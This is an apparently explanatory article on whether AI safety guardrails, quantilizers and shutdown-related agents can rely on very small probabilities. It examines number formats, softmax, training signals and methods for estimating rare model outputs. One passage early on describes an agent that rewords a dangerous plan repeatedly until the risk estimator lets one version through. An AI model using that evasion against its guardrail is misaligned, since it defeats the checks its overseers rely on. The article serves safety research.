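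Bengio and colleagues tried the guardrail on a simulated slot machine with ten arms and 1,024 possible payout settings, which explodes if a payout is too high. With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so the agent survived but earned little. With α close to 1, it blocked little and the machine often exploded. Even a guardrail given the true settings allowed frequent explosions at a threshold of 0.1, because an agent that takes a 10% risk 25 times has a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

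An AI that takes many actions needs a much lower risk threshold, C, for each action. If it takes a billion actions, each with an independent 10^-9 risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%. To keep the total below 0.1%, the designers have to set C at about 10^-12. If the model's estimates are reliable only down to 10^-9, the designers can't use them to confirm that an action meets this threshold.

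| How the model handles risks below 10^-9 | Action with a true risk of 10^-15 | Action with a true risk of 10^-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly | Allowed | Blocked |
| Applies a floor of 10^-9 | Blocked | Blocked |
| Rounds them to zero | Allowed | Allowed |
| Gives unstable estimates | Depends on the wording | Depends on the wording |

If the estimated probability of disaster has a floor above the safety limit, the guardrail blocks every action and the AI is useless. Rounding small probabilities to zero, or treating safety as certain when it is only very likely, allows actions a hundred times riskier than the limit. A billion such actions would have about a 10% chance of causing a disaster.

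A guardrail is too loose when the model underestimates how likely an action is to do harm, but a quantilizer or a KL penalty is too loose when the model overestimates how often people take a harmful action. A designer who uses one model for both kinds of limit therefore can't make both safe by raising all small probabilities or lowering them all.

The designers could raise C to a level the model can estimate, such as 10^-6, and apply the guardrail only to a few important decisions. A thousand decisions at that level carry a total risk of at most 0.1%. This works for a system that makes rare, consequential choices under supervision, but not for one that acts millions of times a day.

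Unstable estimates are a particular problem if the AI itself proposes the actions. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to keep an agent from finding loopholes in the risk estimator. If each rewording of a dangerous plan has an independent 1% chance of receiving a risk estimate below the threshold, an agent that tries 300 versions has a 95% chance of at least one passing.

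## What number formats, softmax and training can represent

A risk limit of 10^-12 is only useful if the computer can store numbers that small and the model can learn roughly correct values for them. Storing them is the easier part. Computers hold most fractions as floating-point numbers, a kind of scientific notation in base 2. In the form given by UW PLSE's *Taxonomy of Small Floating-Point Formats* (2025), a number is

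± 1.m × 2^e.

The exponent e sets a number's size, and the digits of the mantissa m set its precision. For example, 6 is 1.5 × 2^2, and 10^-30 is about 1.27 × 2^-100.

The smallest positive numbers below come from *Defined Formats*, in the documentation of the gfloat software library. The gap is the distance between 1 and the next smaller number the format can represent. It equals 2^-P for a format with P significant binary digits.

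| Format | Smallest positive number | Gap just below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 4.9 × 10^-324 | 1.1 × 10^-16 |
| 32-bit | 1.4 × 10^-45 | 6.0 × 10^-8 |
| 16-bit (FP16) | 6.0 × 10^-8 | 0.00049 |
| bfloat16 | 9.2 × 10^-41 | 0.0039 |
| 8-bit (E5M2) | 1.5 × 10^-5 | 0.125 |
| 8-bit (E4M3) | 0.0020 | 0.0625 |

Bfloat16 also has 16 bits, but it uses 8 for the exponent and 7 for the mantissa, while FP16 uses 5 and 10. Qi, Liu and colleagues explain in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) that bfloat16 became the usual choice for training large language models because its wide range makes underflow rare. The 8-bit formats E4M3 and E5M2 are named for their exponent and mantissa bits. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (2022) recommends E4M3 for a network's weights and activations (the intermediate values it computes) and E5M2 for gradients, which training uses to adjust the weights.

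The 32-bit format can store 10^-30 accurately, but not 1 − 10^-30. The nearest numbers it can store are 1 and 1 − 6 × 10^-8, so 1 − 10^-30 rounds to 1. The same happens in the 64-bit format. Distinguishing 1 − 10^-30 from 1 would require about 100 significant binary digits.

A program can therefore lose a small probability that it could have stored. Suppose it records the probability that a shutdown signal gets through as 1 − 10^-30, then later subtracts this from 1 to find the probability of failure. The result is 0. Recording the probability of failure directly would have preserved the 10^-30.

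Addition can also erase the effect of a tiny probability. Suppose the agent whose bets matter only if a coin lands tails gets a fixed reward of 10 for heads, and the probability of tails is 10^-100. The 64-bit format can store 10^-100, but the expected utilities of the two actions, about 10 + 8 × 10^-100 and 10 + 3 × 10^-100, both round to exactly 10. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) calls this an absorption error. The programmer can avoid it by leaving out the reward for heads, which is the same for every action, and comparing only the small terms.

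### Softmax and log-probabilities

A language model writes text one token at a time. It gives each possible next token a raw score, or logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

P(k) = e^(z_k) / sum of e^(z_j) over all tokens j.

An exponential is never zero, so exact softmax gives every token a positive probability unless a programmer has ruled a token out by setting its logit to minus infinity. If one token's logit is much higher than the rest, a token whose logit is g lower has a probability of about e^-g, so a probability of 10^-100 needs a gap of about 230.

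The exponential in softmax underflows to 0 at a much smaller logit gap in some number formats than in others. The most likely token's probability also rounds to 1, usually long before the other tokens' probabilities underflow.

| Format | Gap at which an unlikely token gets 0 | Lead over all other tokens combined at which the likeliest token gets 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | about 745 | 36.7 |
| 32-bit | about 103 | 16.6 |
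| FP16 | about 17 | 7.6 |
| bfloat16 | about 92 | 5.5 |

*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) gives the saturation points for every format here except FP16. It puts underflow in 32-bit arithmetic at about 88 instead of 103 because it leaves out the smallest numbers, which the format stores with fewer digits. In bfloat16, the program treats the most likely token as certain at a lead of 5.5, although all the other tokens together still have a probability of about 0.4%.

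Programs avoid underflow by working with logarithms:

ln P(k) = z_k − ln(sum of e^(z_j)).

The logarithm of 10^-100 is about −230, which fits in any of these four formats. Logarithms also turn products into sums, which matters even for ordinary text. A passage of 1,000 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a total probability of about 10^-301. The 32-bit format can't represent a number that small, but it can represent the logarithm, which is about −693.

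The logarithm still has to be rounded. Between 128 and 256, bfloat16 can represent only whole numbers, so −230.26 becomes −230 and 10^-100 becomes 1.3 × 10^-100. In the worst case, the logarithm is off by 0.5 and the probability by a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.65. FP16 has steps of one eighth in this range, so the probability is off by at most about 6%. In the 32-bit format, it is off by less than 0.001%.

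These errors are small enough for many purposes. In the earlier example of operators who may notice a failed signal, bfloat16 stores the logarithms of 10^-100 and 3 × 10^-101 as −230 and −231. The computed chance that they notice is then e^-1, or 0.37, instead of 0.3.

Logarithms can prevent saturation too. The logarithm of 1 − 10^-30 is about −10^-30, which a 32-bit number can hold. But standard software calculates it by first adding a tiny number to 1, and the sum rounds to 1. In an example from Barron and colleagues, three options have logits of 9, −9 and −9. The log-probability of the first is about −3 × 10^-8, but the standard functions return 0. Their replacement avoids that addition, so it gets the right answer in the same format.

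Language models also use softmax internally to set how much weight each earlier token gets when the model processes the current one. Some software stores these attention weights in 8 bits. According to *ZYFA* (2026), which examines such software on AMD chips, a weight below 2^-10, or about 0.001, becomes zero in the 8-bit format E4M3 unless the program scales it up first. *P-Cast Precision in FP8 Attention* (2026) favours multiplying the weights by 256, which lowers the cutoff to about 4 × 10^-6. Attention weights are not probabilities of events, but if a long document mentions a rare danger once, rounding could remove any small influence that mention had.

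### How little training says about rare events

A format that can hold 10^-12 is no help if the model has no way to learn that 10^-12 is the right number. In training, a language model's loss on each prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually came next. If an event has a true probability of p and the model predicts q, the average loss exceeds the minimum by

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

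This is the KL divergence between the truth and the prediction. When p and q are both tiny, it is approximately q − p + p ln(p/q). In the table, p is 10^-12.

| Prediction | Extra loss per prediction | Total over a million predictions | Total over 10^13 predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-8 | 10^-8 nats | 0.01 nats | 100,000 nats |
| 10^-12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10^-20 | 1.7 × 10^-11 nats | 0.000017 nats | 170 nats |

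A large language model trains on something like 10^13 tokens. If every token were a chance for an event with probability 10^-12 to happen, the event would happen about ten times, and the model could learn its rate. But very little of the text bears on any particular rare event. With a million relevant examples, the event almost certainly never appears, and an estimate ten thousand times too high adds a hundredth of a nat to the total loss. For a signal that fails with probability 10^-100, even the whole training set would not be enough to learn the rate, because a model that predicted 10^-20 would add only 10^-7 nats to the total loss over all 10^13 tokens.

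When the event never appears in the data, assigning it probability q gives a loss of about q per example, so the loss is lowest when q is exactly 0. Training pushes q down, but the push is proportional to q and weakens as q shrinks. In a simplified case with a single adjustable logit and a step size of 1, each example lowers q by about q², so q is about 1/n after n examples. It reaches 10^-6 after a million examples and 10^-12 after a trillion, so the amount of training sets a floor on q that nobody chose deliberately.

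Developers usually train networks with Adam or a similar algorithm, which divides each gradient by a running average of its size. This keeps the steps large as the gradients shrink. To avoid dividing by zero, Adam adds a small constant ε to the average. Barron and colleagues show that once the gradients fall below ε, the steps shrink too. If training also uses weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights towards zero, the right answer's lead stops growing at about ln(1/ε). They checked this on a small network that learned to add numbers modulo 31.

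| ε | Predicted lead | Measured lead | Probability left for all wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-8 (the default) | 18.4 | 17.9 | 1.7 × 10^-8 |
| 10^-12 | 27.6 | 27.4 | 1.3 × 10^-12 |
| 10^-16 | 36.8 | 36.8 | 1.0 × 10^-16 |

A wrong sum is impossible, so the correct probability is 0 in every row. The probability the network assigns depends on a constant that prevents division by zero. Without weight decay, the lead kept growing. Barron and colleagues note that leads this large are uncommon in standard large-scale training, so the constant may have little effect on the probabilities a chatbot assigns to rare outputs.

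These runs used the corrected softmax. The standard version caused more problems in 32-bit arithmetic, because the right answer's gradient rounds to zero at a lead of 16.6 while the wrong answers' gradients do not. Adam's running averages then shrink, and when the right answer's gradient is no longer rounded to zero, Adam divides it by a number close to zero and takes a huge step. On one task, without weight decay, this cut test accuracy from 61% to 23%. With the corrected version, accuracy rose to 85%.

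A different loss would probably not solve the problem of missing examples. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) discusses a theorem by Brehmer and Strokorb about proper scoring rules, which reward honest forecasts. Under any such rule, a forecast that is wrong about extreme values can score arbitrarily close to the correct forecast. The same forecast might do worse under a second rule, so using several may help a little. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that judging forecasts of rare events can take large samples even when a suitable score exists.

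A model can still get a tiny probability right by combining the probabilities of common events. If it has learned that a fair coin lands heads half the time, it will give 332 heads in a row a probability of about 10^-100 without ever having seen such a run. But small errors compound, so if it assigns heads 0.49 per toss instead of 0.5, the result is about 800 times too small. For an event that doesn't break down into familiar steps, such as a saboteur rigging the shutdown signal, the probability the model assigns depends on how it happens to generalise.

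### Two programs, one model

Even a fixed set of weights does not determine the probabilities exactly. In reinforcement learning, developers usually generate a language model's answers with one program, built for speed, and use another to recompute each token's probability and update the weights. The two sets of probabilities should match, but they can differ because the programs round intermediate results at different points and add numbers in different orders. For example, in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (10^-8 + 1) − 1 is 0, while 10^-8 + (1 − 1) is 10^-8.

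*Where Rounding Happens Matters* (Ke, Cai and Wang, 2026) compared two such programs on three models. With identical weights, the average KL divergence between the programs was 3.8 × 10^-4 to 7.4 × 10^-4 nats per token. This is tens of thousands of times the 10^-8 nats that a model loses by predicting 10^-8 for an event with a true probability of 10^-12. The divergence comes mostly from ordinary tokens, so it does not measure the error on rare ones, but the comparison shows how weak the training signal about a rare event is.

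The mismatch can also ruin training. Four models that Ke and colleagues trained in bfloat16 improved for a while and then collapsed. Keeping some intermediate results in 32 bits prevented the collapse, although it reduced the mismatch by only 9% to 25% in the models where they measured it. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates the cause with a generating program that matches the training program bit for bit. One model's score on held-out maths problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067 with an ordinary generator but rose to 0.534 with the matching one. In a smaller test with the ordinary generator, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the wrong direction after an update.

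Qi and colleagues found that using FP16 for both programs made the mismatch over whole answers about 24 times smaller than in bfloat16, because FP16 has three more mantissa bits. But FP16 has a much narrower range. A probability of 10^-8, which bfloat16 can store directly, rounds to zero in FP16 unless the program works with logarithms.

Averages hide some very large disagreements. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the probabilities that two programs gave to about 12 million tokens for each of two older Qwen models. One was a standard dense model, and the other was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks.

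| Measurement | Dense model | Mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in odds exceeded by one token in a thousand | 2-fold | 7.7-fold |
| Largest difference in odds | 8.4-fold | 260 million-fold |
| Tokens that at least one program rounded to probability 1 | 3.7% | 0.5% |

A tiny rounding difference can change which experts a token goes to, and the results then diverge. In a smaller sample, the two programs chose the same experts in all 24 layers for only 8% of tokens. Even on that 8%, the two programs' results differed more for the mixture of experts than for the dense model, so different choices don't explain everything. Yu and colleagues suggest that different choices earlier in the text may still have had an effect.

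The typical difference in odds hardly depended on how likely the token was. So when a model gives a token a probability of 0.999999, the remaining millionth is about as uncertain, in proportion, as the odds of an ordinary guess. Most of these errors are less than twofold, which is small enough for a mechanism that only requires a positive number. They are a bigger problem for a guardrail that blocks every action with a risk above 10^-12, because an AI that takes a billion actions creates many chances for an unusually large error.

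### Rare tokens in reinforcement learning

Some engineers deal with unreliable small probabilities by removing them. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that if rounding shifts each logit by at most δ, then to a first approximation the logarithm of a token's probability p shifts by at most 2δ(1 − p). This limit is close to zero for a near-certain token and largest for a rare one. Rounding raises the probabilities of some rare tokens and lowers others, and the generating program is more likely to pick those with raised probabilities. The rare tokens that reach the training program are therefore mostly ones whose probability the generator had overestimated.

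Their remedy excludes every token whose probability is less than e^-13 (about 2.3 × 10^-6) times that of the most likely token. This kept the mismatch stable on a 14-billion-parameter model. Combined with an earlier correction, it beat the best score of uncorrected training on a maths test by about 27%. The remedy is probably worthwhile for ordinary training, since the excluded tokens are nearly all noise. But it deliberately rounds their probabilities to zero, so a safety mechanism that depended on those tokens would stop working.

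When reinforcement learning includes rare tokens, they can dominate the updates. In *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) show that the gradient from a sampled token is roughly proportional to 1 − p, so an unlikely token changes the model more than a likely one. When they updated a model using only tokens with a probability below 0.25, the probabilities of all tokens changed in much the same way as in a full update. Among tokens above 0.75 that training was supposed to make more likely, slightly fewer than half did become more likely. Giving rare tokens less weight and updating them separately improved results on logic puzzles by up to 46%. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) reports a similar imbalance, with tokens below 0.2 alone giving a gradient about four times the size of the full one and tokens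 above 0.8 alone giving one half its size.

*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) finds that training changes unlikely tokens only weakly. This and the earlier result can both be true, because an unlikely token has a large effect when the model produces it, but the model seldom does, so its average effect is small. In these experiments, "unlikely" means a probability of something like 10%. Yang and colleagues note that each update averages over hundreds of thousands of tokens. At 300,000 tokens per update, a token with a probability of 10^-12 would come up about once in three million updates.

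A token's probability will change even when an update leaves that token out, because all tokens share the same weights. When Yang and colleagues left likely tokens out of an update, the probabilities of those tokens changed more than when they updated those tokens alone. The probability of a very rare token can presumably drift in the same way, with almost no examples to correct it.

### Output probabilities and beliefs

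All these measurements concern the probabilities a model gives to tokens, which are different from its beliefs about events. Suppose a user asks whether a shutdown signal will fail, and the model gives the answer "yes" a probability of 10^-6. That probability may reflect how often people answer such questions with "yes", including by mistake or as a joke, more than the reliability of the signal.

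The model could also write the probability as text, such as "10^-100". It might give each token of that answer a probability of 90%, so no token probability would come near underflow. It could then divide one such number by another in writing, or have a program do it to as many digits as necessary. In written reasoning, tiny probabilities such as 10^-30 are as easy to represent as large ones such as 1 − 10^-30.

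A network might also represent an event's probability in its activations without stating it in its output. If it used something like a logarithm, even bfloat16 could hold the natural log of 10^-100, about −230, to the nearest whole number. But the network might represent both 10^-12 and 10^-100 only roughly, as "practically impossible", since learning the difference would barely reduce the training loss.

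The proposals depend on different kinds of probability. A quantilizer or a KL penalty uses the output probabilities of the base policy, so errors in softmax and in training affect it directly. Armstrong's agent with the lost signal and Thornley's agents with unlikely shutdown times need beliefs about how likely events are, which a language model could write down. But the model could write "10^-100" correctly and then choose as if the signal could never fail, or as if it failed one time in a hundred.

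## What language models assign to rare and impossible events

Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so nobody can check directly whether a language model gives it the right one. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, used an artificial language instead. They trained a GPT-2-type network on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as the language, so they could calculate the true probability of any sentence by multiplying the network's token probabilities. "So what's going to happen?" had a probability of about 3 × 10^-8, and a sentence about fisheries in a global financial crisis had one of about 10^-18.

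They then trained new models on a million sentences of this language and tested them on 500,000 others. The models gave most of the test sentences too low a probability, and the shortfall was larger for rarer sentences. After about five passes over the training sentences, a model gave them almost exactly the right probabilities, but its probabilities for unseen sentences stayed too low. Training on 30 million sentences reduced the error at first, but then the improvement levelled off.

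LeBrun and colleagues found that the model had assigned the probability missing from rare sentences to nonsensical ones. They scrambled the test sentences by swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing up to 30 tokens in each, and the model gave the badly scrambled versions too much probability. Because the model underestimates rare sentences and overestimates nonsense, raising or lowering every small probability would fix one error and worsen the other. A quantilizer that used such a model as its base policy would give too little probability to people's unusual but sensible actions and too much to actions that nobody would take.

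The models were small, and in most tests they had the same design as the network that defined the language. This shared design should have made the language easier to learn than English, so an unfair test probably doesn't explain the errors.

Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, explain why a model might spread probability over nonsense. If it gives a word zero probability and the word then appears, its loss is infinite, so it does better to put a little probability on everything. They describe the model's prediction as a mixture:

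P(word) = λ × P*(word) + (1 − λ) × Q(word).

Hewitt and colleagues treat a language model's next-word distribution as a mixture, λP* + (1 − λ)Q, where P* is the true distribution, Q is nearly even over the whole vocabulary, and λ is close to 1. If λ is 0.8 and the vocabulary has 50,000 words, a word that could never come next still gets a probability of about 0.2/50,000, or 4 × 10^-6. This would be a probability floor, but Hewitt and colleagues present the mixture as an idealization and did not measure a floor in any real model.

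Even if a model gives every word a minimum probability, the minimum for a whole sentence is far smaller. Ten impossible words in a row, each with a probability of 4 × 10^-6, have a combined probability of about 10^-54. In practice, though, one strange word makes the next more likely, because the resulting context did not appear in the model's training data. Hewitt and colleagues show this with a simple model that predicts each word from the previous four. With smoothing, it wrote a few sensible words about a medical disorder and then produced gibberish.

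Programs that generate text from a language model often remove unlikely words. A common method, top-p sampling, keeps the most likely words until their probabilities add up to a set share, such as 95%, and gives the rest a probability of zero. GPT-2 gives "Trump" a 96% chance of following "Donald" at the start of a document, so a 95% share rules out every other word. Hewitt and colleagues propose a gentler method that removes only words with a probability below about 0.0009, or below a lower cutoff when many words are plausible. The same system can therefore give every word a minimum probability above zero in the model's predictions, but give some words a probability of exactly zero when it generates text. Designers who use a language model as a base policy have to decide which distribution they mean.

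### Do larger models do better?

Larger models predict text much better on average, but this need not fix their errors on rare text. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, tested four families of models with up to 72 billion parameters. They compared how unpredictable a model's own writing is, by its own probabilities, with how badly it predicts human writing. For a perfect model, the two would be equal. Human text stayed about equally predictable to the tested models throughout, while the models' own text became less and less predictable as it went on.

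Their explanation is that a model sometimes produces a token it saw only once in training and then loses its way. Suppose the frequency of the token ranked i is proportional to 1/i^α. After m training examples, the chance of producing a token seen exactly once is roughly proportional to

m^(1/α − 1).

For ordinary text, α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to 0. More data barely lowers the chance, because there are always more rare words that appear only once in the training data. For computer code, α is about 1.5 and the exponent is −1/3, so a thousand times as much data would cut the chance by a factor of ten.

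The measurements roughly matched this. The gap for code shrank with model size with an exponent of about −0.3, but for Wikipedia articles and stories the exponent was only about −0.05. Even the two newer families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, had an exponent of about −0.13 for text. At that rate, closing nine tenths of the gap would take a model about 50 million times larger.

Tuning a model to follow instructions made its writing less random and its predictions of human text worse, and the largest tuned models ended up not random enough. A chatbot may therefore give unusual but reasonable text too little probability, even if the model it was tuned from spread probability too widely.

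This comparison is indirect evidence about tiny probabilities because it averages over whole passages. A model could do well on it and still misjudge the probability of a particular sentence by a factor of a million. But the results give a reason to doubt that scale alone will correct the errors that LeBrun and colleagues found in small models.

### Unlikely and impossible events

How often people write about something is a poor guide to whether it can happen. For example, they mention dragons more often than most real species of beetle. Researchers therefore compare sentences that are as similar as possible except in whether the events they describe could happen.

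In 2023 Carina Kauf and colleagues tested five language models on pairs of sentences such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". The models almost always gave the possible event a higher probability than the impossible one. They were less consistent when both events were possible but one was unlikely, as with a nanny tutoring a boy and a boy tutoring a nanny.

These pairs are easy in that the possible sentence is also the more typical one. In 2025 James Michaelov and colleagues tested pairs in which the impossible sentence used words that often occur together. In one pair, a car gets a parking ticket from an explorer, which is odd but possible, or from a brake, which is impossible. In some conditions every model they tested, including Llama 3, did worse than chance at giving the possible sentence the higher probability. A safety mechanism that used sentence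 probabilities to judge what is possible could therefore rank an impossible event above a rare but possible one.

*Shades of Zero* (2025), by Hu, Sosa and Ullman, further divides impossible events into those people can imagine happening in some other world, such as levitating a feather with one's mind, and those that make no sense in any world, such as levitating a feather with the number five. People rate the likelihood of both kinds at close to zero but can still sort them into different categories, and language models also tend to give different probabilities to sentences describing each kind. A difference between two sentence probabilities can therefore reflect how much sense the sentences make, even when neither event could happen.

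A model may also contain information that its sentence probabilities do not reveal, and *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) looks for it in the network's activations. The researchers took sentences describing probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable events and recorded the activations at the final full stop. They averaged the differences in activations between two categories, such as improbable and impossible, to find a direction in activation space. They then used directions found with one set of sentences to classify sentences from other sets. In one set, the four kinds of sentence are thought to be about equally common in ordinary text, so a model could not have told them apart by frequency alone.

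Easwaran's defence of zero probabilities requires an agent to keep a list of what is possible alongside its probabilities. A direction that separates improbable from impossible events is a rough version of such a list. An agent that consulted this list could keep planning for the loss of a shutdown signal even after rounding the probability of that loss to zero. But finding the direction does not show that a model uses it to choose between actions, and four categories are too coarse for most of the proposals. A wire failure that happens once in 10^12 attempts and one that happens once in 10^100 would both be classed as improbable.

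### Probabilities stated in words

A language model can state a probability as small as 10^-30, but how often people write a number may affect whether the model chooses it. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment by McCoy and colleagues in which GPT-4 had to decode a simple cipher. It succeeded 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words, although the decoding rule was the same. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones that reason at length may be much less affected. If they still have some of this bias, they would tend to write "one in a million" when their evidence pointed to one in 40 million, because people write "one in a million" so often.

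Forecasts of tiny probabilities are harder to check against what happens than forecasts of 30%. Suppose a model gives the same forecast for every question in a large benchmark of 10,000 independent questions.

| Forecast for each question | Chance that none of the 10,000 events happens, if the forecast is right |
|---|---|
| 10^-4 | 37% |
| 10^-6 | 99% |
| 10^-12 | 99.999999% |

If none of the events happens, the evidence favours 10^-6 over 10^-4 by less than three to one, and it hardly distinguishes 10^-6 from 10^-12. The researchers would need ten trillion questions to see about ten events with a probability of 10^-12. Choosing questions that seem likely to produce surprises would not help, because the events in those questions would not have a probability of 10^-12.

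Mistakes in the records cause more trouble than the shortage of events. Suppose scorekeepers record a false "yes" for one question in a thousand. The 10,000 questions will then contain about ten recorded events, even if none happened. The forecast with the best expected score is 0.1% for every question, so a model trained on these records would learn to assign every event a probability at least as high as the scorekeepers' error rate.

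Consistency is easier to test, because nobody has to wait for an outcome. If a model puts the risk of a signal failure at one in a million for the year and the same for each month, its monthly answers add up to about 12 times its yearly one. If it gives the signal a 99.9999% chance of getting through but a 10^-9 chance of failing, the first answer implies a failure risk a thousand times the second. Researchers can also reword the question, or ask about each cause of failure separately and compare the sum with the model's answer for the whole.

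These tests can expose an unstable estimate or saturation, but a model can pass them and still be wrong. If it starts from a figure for the wire that is a million times too high and calculates correctly from there, all its answers will agree. Splitting an event into parts helps most when the parts are common enough to check separately. For example, if a failure needs three faults, each with a probability of 10^-4, engineers can measure each fault in a laboratory and calculate a probability of 10^-12 for the failure. This calculation assumes that the faults are independent. If a single power surge caused all three once in a million attempts, the true risk would be about a million times the calculated one.

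### Estimating what a model will do

Outsiders may care more about how a model will behave than about the probabilities it assigns to events. A developer might want to know the chance that a model writes a dangerous instruction, even if it would do so only once in a billion conversations. The model almost certainly won't do this in an ordinary test, but it probably will over several billion conversations.

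Anyone who can see a language model's token probabilities can calculate the probability of one particular text, even if it is 10^-100, by multiplying them with the formula in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026). The probability of a dangerous instruction is harder to calculate because it is the sum over every possible wording. If there are 10^30 wordings with a probability of 10^-50 each, the total is 10^-20, but no computer can list them all to add them up.

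Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a simpler version of this problem, estimating how often a model would output a particular target token. Their models always output the most likely next token, so the only randomness is in the input. They drew the input tokens independently from one of eight distributions, such as Spanish words, fragments of Python code or capital letters that follow "He screamed:".

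"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" used small models with one, two or four layers so that the true probabilities could be measured by brute force. It ran each model on 2^32 random inputs, about 4.3 billion, and chose target outputs that came up with a probability between 10^-9 and 10^-5. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so ordinary sampling would usually miss the target.

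**Importance sampling** draws inputs from a different distribution, where the target is more common, and then corrects for the change. If input x has probability p(x) under the original distribution and r(x) under the new one, each draw of x that produces the target counts as p(x)/r(x) instead of 1. Suppose only one input produces the target, and its probability is 10^-8 under the original distribution and 1% under the new one. About one draw in a hundred then produces the target, and each of those counts as 10^-6, so the average over all draws is about 10^-8, the original probability.

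The new distribution is difficult to choose. One of Wu and Hilton's methods adjusts the probability of each input token separately, according to how much that token raises the target's logit on average. Another takes a random walk through whole inputs, replacing one token at a time and favouring inputs with a high target logit. The walk can find tokens that raise the logit only in combination, and it did better on the four-layer model.

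Both methods fail if they never find an input that produces the target, but **activation extrapolation** doesn't need to find one. Wu and Hilton's Quadratic Logit Decomposition records the model's final activations on 65,000 ordinary inputs and splits each into two parts. It then combines the first part from every input with the second part from every other, giving about 4.3 billion artificial activations. The estimate is the share of these that would make the model output the target. The calculation is quick because the program can sort the parts instead of checking every pair. The estimate is accurate only if the two parts are independent.

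A simpler method measures how far the target's logit falls below the highest logit, fits a bell curve to these shortfalls and estimates the target's probability from the curve's tail.

Wu and Hilton reported squared errors in the logarithm of the probability. Converted into factors, the typical errors are as follows.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every target | 13-fold | 14-fold | 14-fold |
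| Bell curve | 11-fold | 12-fold | 12-fold |
| Recombined activations | 7-fold | 9-fold | 9-fold |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 4-fold | 6-fold | 7-fold |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 6-fold | 6-fold | 5-fold |

Wu and Hilton calculated these figures after applying a correction fitted to the true probabilities. They needed it because many of the raw estimates were exactly zero, and a logarithmic score is undefined at zero. Someone estimating an unknown risk could not fit this correction, because they would not know the true probabilities. They therefore could not count on an error of about fivefold, which would be acceptable in many risk assessments.

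Importance sampling performed better, but Wu and Hilton are more interested in extrapolation. They give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Finding an input that produces a chosen output is practically impossible, so importance sampling would return zero. Treating the output as random instead gives a probability of 2^-256, or about 10^-77. An estimate can be this small when it is based on an understanding of how the system works.

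They also hope that developers could train a model to lower its estimated chance of doing harm. With importance sampling, this means finding harmful cases and training on them, which developers already do. Extrapolation might reduce risks that nobody can find an example of.

### A new score and a method with many levels

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without the fitted correction. To do this they needed a score that stays finite when an estimate is zero. If p is the true probability and q the estimate, their loss is

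the integral from p to q of (t − p)/(t + ε)^α dt,

multiplied by p^(α − 2) so that a tenfold error costs about the same whether the true probability is 10^-5 or 10^-9. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite at zero. The other constant, α, sets how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. At 1.5 the two are equally bad. With α at 2 and ε at 0, the formula gives Itakura–Saito loss, the main score in Wu and Hilton's paper.

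| Estimate | Loss with α = 2 and ε = 0 | Loss with α = 1.5 and a tiny ε |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| 10 times too low | 6.7 | 3.0 |
| 100 times too high | 3.6 | about 16 |
| 100 times too low | 94 | about 16 |
| Zero | infinite | about 30 if the truth is 10^-9, about 3,400 if it is 10^-5 |

Both versions are proper scoring rules, so they reward honest estimates. The right α depends on the use. Someone auditing a system for catastrophic risks would choose a high value because they would rather have a false alarm than miss a danger.

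The new method, a form of multilevel splitting, replaces one very rare event with a series of fairly common ones. It starts with 2,000 activations from ordinary inputs and scores each by how close the target token's logit is to the highest logit. It sets a threshold that about 40% of them meet, discards the rest and copies the survivors until there are 2,000 again. It then moves each copy in up to 900 small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it back below the threshold. It repeats this process with higher thresholds until the target token has the highest logit. The estimate is the product of the fractions that survived each level, so estimating a probability of 10^-9 takes about 23 levels, since 0.4^23 is about 7 × 10^-10.

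Parulekar and Liu use a Student-t distribution to determine which activations are plausible in the random steps. This distribution looks like a bell curve but gives extreme values much more probability.

| Method | Average loss with α = 1.5 (one, two and four layers) | Average loss with α = 2 and a tiny ε (one, two and four layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Multilevel splitting | 17, 51, 28 | 670, 20,500, 4,500 |
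| Recombined activations | 67, 54, 47 | 8, 2,000, 860 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 225, 443, 707 | 84,000, 338,000, 538,000 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 456, 453, 380 | 312,000, 285,000, 279,000 |

Without the correction, importance sampling falls from first place to last because it often returns zero. Multilevel splitting is best or nearly tied for best when overestimates and underestimates count equally. Recombining activations does best when underestimates count for more, because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest targets. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the code for recombining activations, which improved that method's results.

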